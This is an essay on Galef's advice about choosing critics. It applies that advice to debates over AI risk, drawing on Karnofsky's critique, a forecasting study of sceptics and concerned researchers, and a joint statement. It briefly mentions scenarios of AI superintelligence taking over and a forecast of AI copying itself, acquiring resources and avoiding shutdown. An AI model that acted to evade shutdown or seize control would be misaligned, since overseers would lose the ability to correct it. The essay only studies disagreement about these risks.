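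Elga's view seems to imply that people should suspend judgment on everything their clever friends dispute. He replies that people rarely count those friends as peers. Suppose, for example, that Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth thoughtful and well informed. But they have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Beth has been wrong often enough, Ann should become more confident when Beth disagrees, as in the last row of the table.

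This supports Galef's doubts about teams of rivals, since people can reasonably give little weight to opponents they think are usually wrong. It also gives a reason to listen to critics with similar views, whose disagreement is harder to dismiss. But Ann considers Beth thoughtful though mistaken, so Beth would pass Galef's test for a good critic, and Elga would still let Ann discount her conclusion. The people Ann counts as peers will usually agree with her about abortion. Her low opinion of Beth's judgment is only as sound as her own views on souls and rights, and Beth can use the same reasoning against her.

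Elga says he has no substantive answer to how people should rate their advisers in the first place, which is what the objection to Galef is about. But he is discussing how much weight to give someone's conclusion. Ann may still learn a lot from Beth's arguments, and Galef mainly wants people to hear arguments.

John Stuart Mill worried instead that people would hear only weak versions of opposing views. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) insists that people hear opinions from "persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can. A critic who already grants most of your points may be easy to listen to because they hold only a weak version of the opposing view. Sincere belief doesn't guarantee a good presentation, though, and Carey and Ventham suggest it isn't necessary for one either, since university professors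 have to present views they don't hold.

Mill also anticipated the problem with choosing critics who seem reasonable. He observed that any opponent who argues with feeling and is hard to answer will strike people as intemperate. He valued one-sided advocates because they force others to notice neglected truths. Mill thought Jean-Jacques Rousseau was wrong more often than the admirers of civilization he attacked, but recognized truths they had missed.

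Yet Mill conceded much of what Galef says about hostile critics. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans worse, and that they reject a truth "all the more violently because proclaimed by persons regarded as opponents". He expected calmer bystanders to benefit. Society may therefore need critics like Rousseau, even if a committed opponent of Rousseau would learn more from someone gentler.

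### Checking your choice of critics

Galef's defenders can reply that she is advising people where to start. In the passage that Kling quotes, she offers readers "the best chance of learning from disagreement", which doesn't rule out harsher critics later. Learning from a moderate opponent may also make a less congenial one easier to follow. But the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* lists no later stage of moving on to harsher critics, so readers could easily stop at the first comfortable one.

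Another reply uses the selective skeptic test, a thought experiment from Galef's chapter on noticing bias. You imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side and ask how credible you would find it then. With a critic you find unreasonable, you can imagine someone with the same manners and qualifications arguing for your side. If you would call that person reasonable, it is probably the critic's conclusion that bothers you. You can also ask how much you would have to change if a critic you do like turned out to be right. If the answer is very little, you have probably chosen someone who barely disagrees with you.

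The test can expose a double standard, but it can't show that the standard itself is wrong. Galef herself says that such thought experiments don't reveal what is true or fair. Nguyen's teenager could apply her standards consistently and still distrust every honest outsider, because she has false beliefs about who lies.

Facts that people can check, like the testimony that Romm dared Taylor to reread, provide some protection against this. But Nguyen points out that nearly all evidence depends on trust somewhere. Even a climate scientist relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers, and Taylor had to trust the temperature record. Checking also tends to persuade only the person who does it. Edgar Welch believed Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant, and took a rifle to the restaurant to investigate. He found no captive children and gave himself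 up. Members of the online forum where he had read about the theory decided that he was a paid actor.

Most of Galef's readers have chosen to read a book about their own biases and are more likely to be in a bubble than in Nguyen's kind of echo chamber, so their main danger is choosing critics who are too mild. The selective skeptic test and some fact-checking should reduce that danger, but they help much less with a mistaken premise that everyone you respect shares. To find such a premise, you would need at least one critic who rejects it, and that critic will probably seem less reasonable than the others. Advice about choosing among outsiders is little help to someone who distrusts them all, and an outsider like Stevenson may have to reach out first.

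## How have rationalists and people who dispute AI risk used the advice?

Rationalists welcomed *The Scout Mindset*, but few have described trying its advice about critics. In his *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, Bensinger called the book the best one for recruiting people to effective altruism, although Galef says little about the movement in it. In February 2023 he posted "Elements of Rationalist Discourse", a set of ground rules for discussion that links back to the outline. Both posts draw directly on Galef and spread her general ideal, but neither shows anyone choosing critics differently.

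One effective altruist tried the habit and kept a public log. After finishing the book, the reader marked three of Galef's closing suggestions, including the one about finding a source with a good chance of changing your mind. The reader started a Twitter list for such sources, which soon had one account, and found more material through an internship at a public affairs firm, where the work already involved following the other side's media. The reader planned to note points of agreement and disagreement in each article, and suspected that insulting tweets from opponents of vaccines would only be polarizing, as Galef would expect. The log shows a sincere attempt, but it contains too little to show whether the habit changes beliefs.

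### Galef's dinners for experts who disagree

Galef had tried to arrange better disagreements herself before the book came out. In a 2017 interview with Wiblin, *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, she described her part-time work on a project for Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. She looked for important questions that divide thoughtful, well-informed people, then invited experts on each side to dinner with guests from technology, finance, government and the media. Her first example of such a question was whether superintelligent AI is on the horizon and would turn out well, though the dinner she described was about technology companies' hold on people's attention.

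At that dinner the guests looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind on the main issue. One was the factual question of whether apps cause depression and anxiety. Galef doubted the evidence that they do, but said that solid evidence would make her much more concerned. Another crux, about values, was whether an app can harm people who know its effects and still choose to use it.

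Galef had learned to ask her guests to work out exactly where their views diverged. She found this more productive than asking them to change each other's minds, or even to reach agreement, because people who are busy persuading tend to miss the other person's actual reasons. She had a hunch that it might even be the better way to change a mind.

Wiblin doubted that cruxes explain most disagreements. He said people build up their worldviews over a lifetime in "a thousand little brushstrokes", and no single one determines the whole. Galef agreed that people rarely find one question whose answer would reverse both their views.

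### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest early example of the kind of critic Galef recommends in the debate over AI risk, though he wrote nine years before her book and so wasn't responding to her advice. In May 2012, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell with a co-founder, he posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to make a future superintelligent AI safe. Karnofsky shared its broader goal, since he considered reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause for donors. But he thought the institute's arguments were wrong and that acting on them might increase the danger.

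He had three main objections. An AI that pursued a supposedly safe goal with great power would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made any mistake. Developers could instead build "tools" that, like Google Maps, would calculate the options and display them without acting. And the institute's scenario required many specific assumptions to be true at once. He also doubted that the institute was competent.

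Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or had no clear written answer yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, thanked Karnofsky for a rare, detailed and well-meant critique, then disputed the idea of tools. He argued that a system producing useful plans still has to search for them, and that people may not be able to tell whether the plan it shows them is safe.

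By 2016 Karnofsky had publicly changed his mind about the importance of the problem and made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, which he led at the time. His shared goal probably helped him get such a serious hearing. How much the exchange changed his mind is harder to judge, because AI advanced quickly in those four years and he talked to many other researchers.

### An eight-week test

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and gave them far more time to discuss it than most critics get. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, does not list Galef in its references, but the team recruited much as she recommends, looking for participants who were collaborative and could explain their reasons well.

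The study included 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. In an earlier tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

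The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky, the former critic. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls the pair had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when a discussion became combative.

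The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
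| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

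Misunderstanding, which Galef warns often keeps people from agreeing, doesn't seem to have been the main problem here. Each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its opponents did. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics, though some people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

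### Cruxes that settle very little

The groups came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events before 2030. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent.

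Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of about 23 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19. With a 22 percent chance of the first outcome, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than the present one.

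Part of the reason is that someone whose beliefs are consistent can't expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, or they should have moved it already. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most evidence to leave those estimates roughly unchanged.

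Most of the disagreement came from broader beliefs, as Wiblin had suspected. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted long theoretical arguments, and thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This fits Galef's point that beliefs depend on one another, since a sceptic who accepted the case for AI risk would also have to change their mind about how to predict the future.

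A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same, so the concerned group's reliance on theory may not reflect a general preference for theory. Another commenter thought this was probably right, but still took the outcome as a strong sign that the case for high risk is weak, because it had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. But these records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and nobody has shown that they predict accuracy on questions about 2100.

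The study did not compare good critics with bad ones, so the sides might have stayed even further apart with ruder opponents. But it shows that intelligent, mostly civil critics, plenty of time and a sound grasp of the arguments are not always enough to bring the sides to agree.

Scientists often settle disagreements better when they can collect data together. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth resolved much of their dispute over money and happiness. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Working with a neutral referee, they found that the levelling-off was real but affected only the least happy fifth of people. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of participants in such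 collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not and 41 percent said it was complicated. The AI forecasters had no comparable data about 2100.

### What has happened since

Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of their questions to resolve in 2030, but some forecasts from the earlier tournament have already proved wrong. Superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to advances on AI benchmarks that happened.

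This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the pace of AI, but it need not make them more afraid of AI. The sceptics already thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They also gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10 percent, and said that AI solving them would hardly affect their estimate of catastrophe.

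Some people do change their minds in a single conversation. In the podcast episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a student named Liam Robins raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3 to 8 percent while debating the host, who called it one of the biggest changes ever seen on the show. People who agree to such a debate are probably easier to persuade than most, yet his estimate rose by only five percentage points.

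Other opponents have looked for common ground without trying to agree on a forecast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, people from both sides published a joint statement. They agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing. They still disagreed about how soon such AI is likely to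 arrive and how abruptly it would change the world.

This looks like Galef's third kind of critic, someone who shares your goals but sees the world very differently. One sceptic in the earlier forecasting study expressed the same kind of agreement, writing that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### Why good critics are scarce

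People worried about AI who want to follow Galef's advice may struggle to find suitable critics. On a forum for effective altruists, a self-described critic of the case for existential risk from AI argues that people who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to write, organize and prepare answers to objections, while people who doubt this have little reason to spend their evenings on the subject. The critic compares the doubters to atheists, who rarely go door to door like missionaries, because few of them think much depends on it.

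The sceptics who do write about AI risk usually have some other motive, such as political hostility, dislike of particular people, or the fun of mocking them. As a result, their articles tend to be hostile or lazy, whether or not their conclusion is correct. This supports Galef's warning about the critics people meet by default. Anyone who judges the sceptical case by those critics will underestimate it.

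The explanation is only partly convincing. Another forum user replied that many early advocates of AI safety worked without money or status, and that careful work on either side comes from people who care about the truth anyway. But even careful people will usually work on something else if they think a risk is negligible.

Effective altruists may also discourage their good critics. The same critic complains that a hostile magazine article drew long replies from prominent members of the movement, while a careful academic paper received modest approval and a few comments. The critic advises readers to pick out the good points in hostile articles, pay neutral people to study the question, and promote good-faith criticism when it appears. The critic also warns against relying on friendly insiders, who may share the reader's mistakes.

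LessWrong users have made a similar complaint about their own site. One wrote that several excellent critics of pessimism about AI had cut back on posting because it was gruelling and unrewarding, and that users hold optimistic arguments to a higher standard than pessimistic ones. Someone who helps run the site agreed that it tends towards evaporative cooling, the loss of its more moderate members. Staff said they try to moderate critics of AI risk more leniently and favour new perspectives when choosing posts to promote. The user who complained did not name the critics, so it is hard to tell how serious the loss is.

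Others on LessWrong reply that the site is open to criticism but that most intelligent critics haven't engaged with the arguments. One user cited Steven Pinker and Neil deGrasse Tyson, whose objections, in this user's view, amount to suggestions like unplugging the machine. The same user counted the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher William MacAskill as critics who had thought seriously about the subject, and had lowered their own estimate of the chance of doom because such people disagree. This comes close to passing Galef's test, which requires naming critics you find reasonable.

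But good critics don't always remain critics. When one LessWrong user complained that the field had no good critics, another replied that Karnofsky used to be one "but then changed his mind". Hanson is still a critic, but a third user found his outlook so different that it was hard to learn much from him. Galef expects this difficulty when people lack common ground. The same user also wanted critics who would expect a reply and stay to answer it. A sceptic responded that he would welcome replies but found them frustratingly hard to get.

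### Whom do the sceptics take seriously?

Sceptics can take the same test by naming someone worried about AI whom they consider thoughtful. Narayanan and Kapoor pass easily, since they wrote a joint statement with such people. Most of the sceptics in the forecasting study also seem to have respected their opponents. Several listed AI's unexpectedly fast progress among the concerned side's best arguments. Blake was less generous and wrote that the other team spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity".

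In the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their own estimates would change if at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop to 6 percent, but the median sceptic would not move. This is weak evidence that sceptics distrust safety researchers, because someone who starts at 0.1 percent has almost no room to become less worried. A fairer question would be how sceptics would react if a safety researcher who had been relaxed about the risk became alarmed.

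The sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1 percent if the typical superforecaster came to think extinction at least 5 percent likely. For each group, the most informative question that could be settled before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than just following their friends. Even so, after eight weeks of talking to the other side, both groups still expected to learn more if their own side changed its mind than if the other side did.
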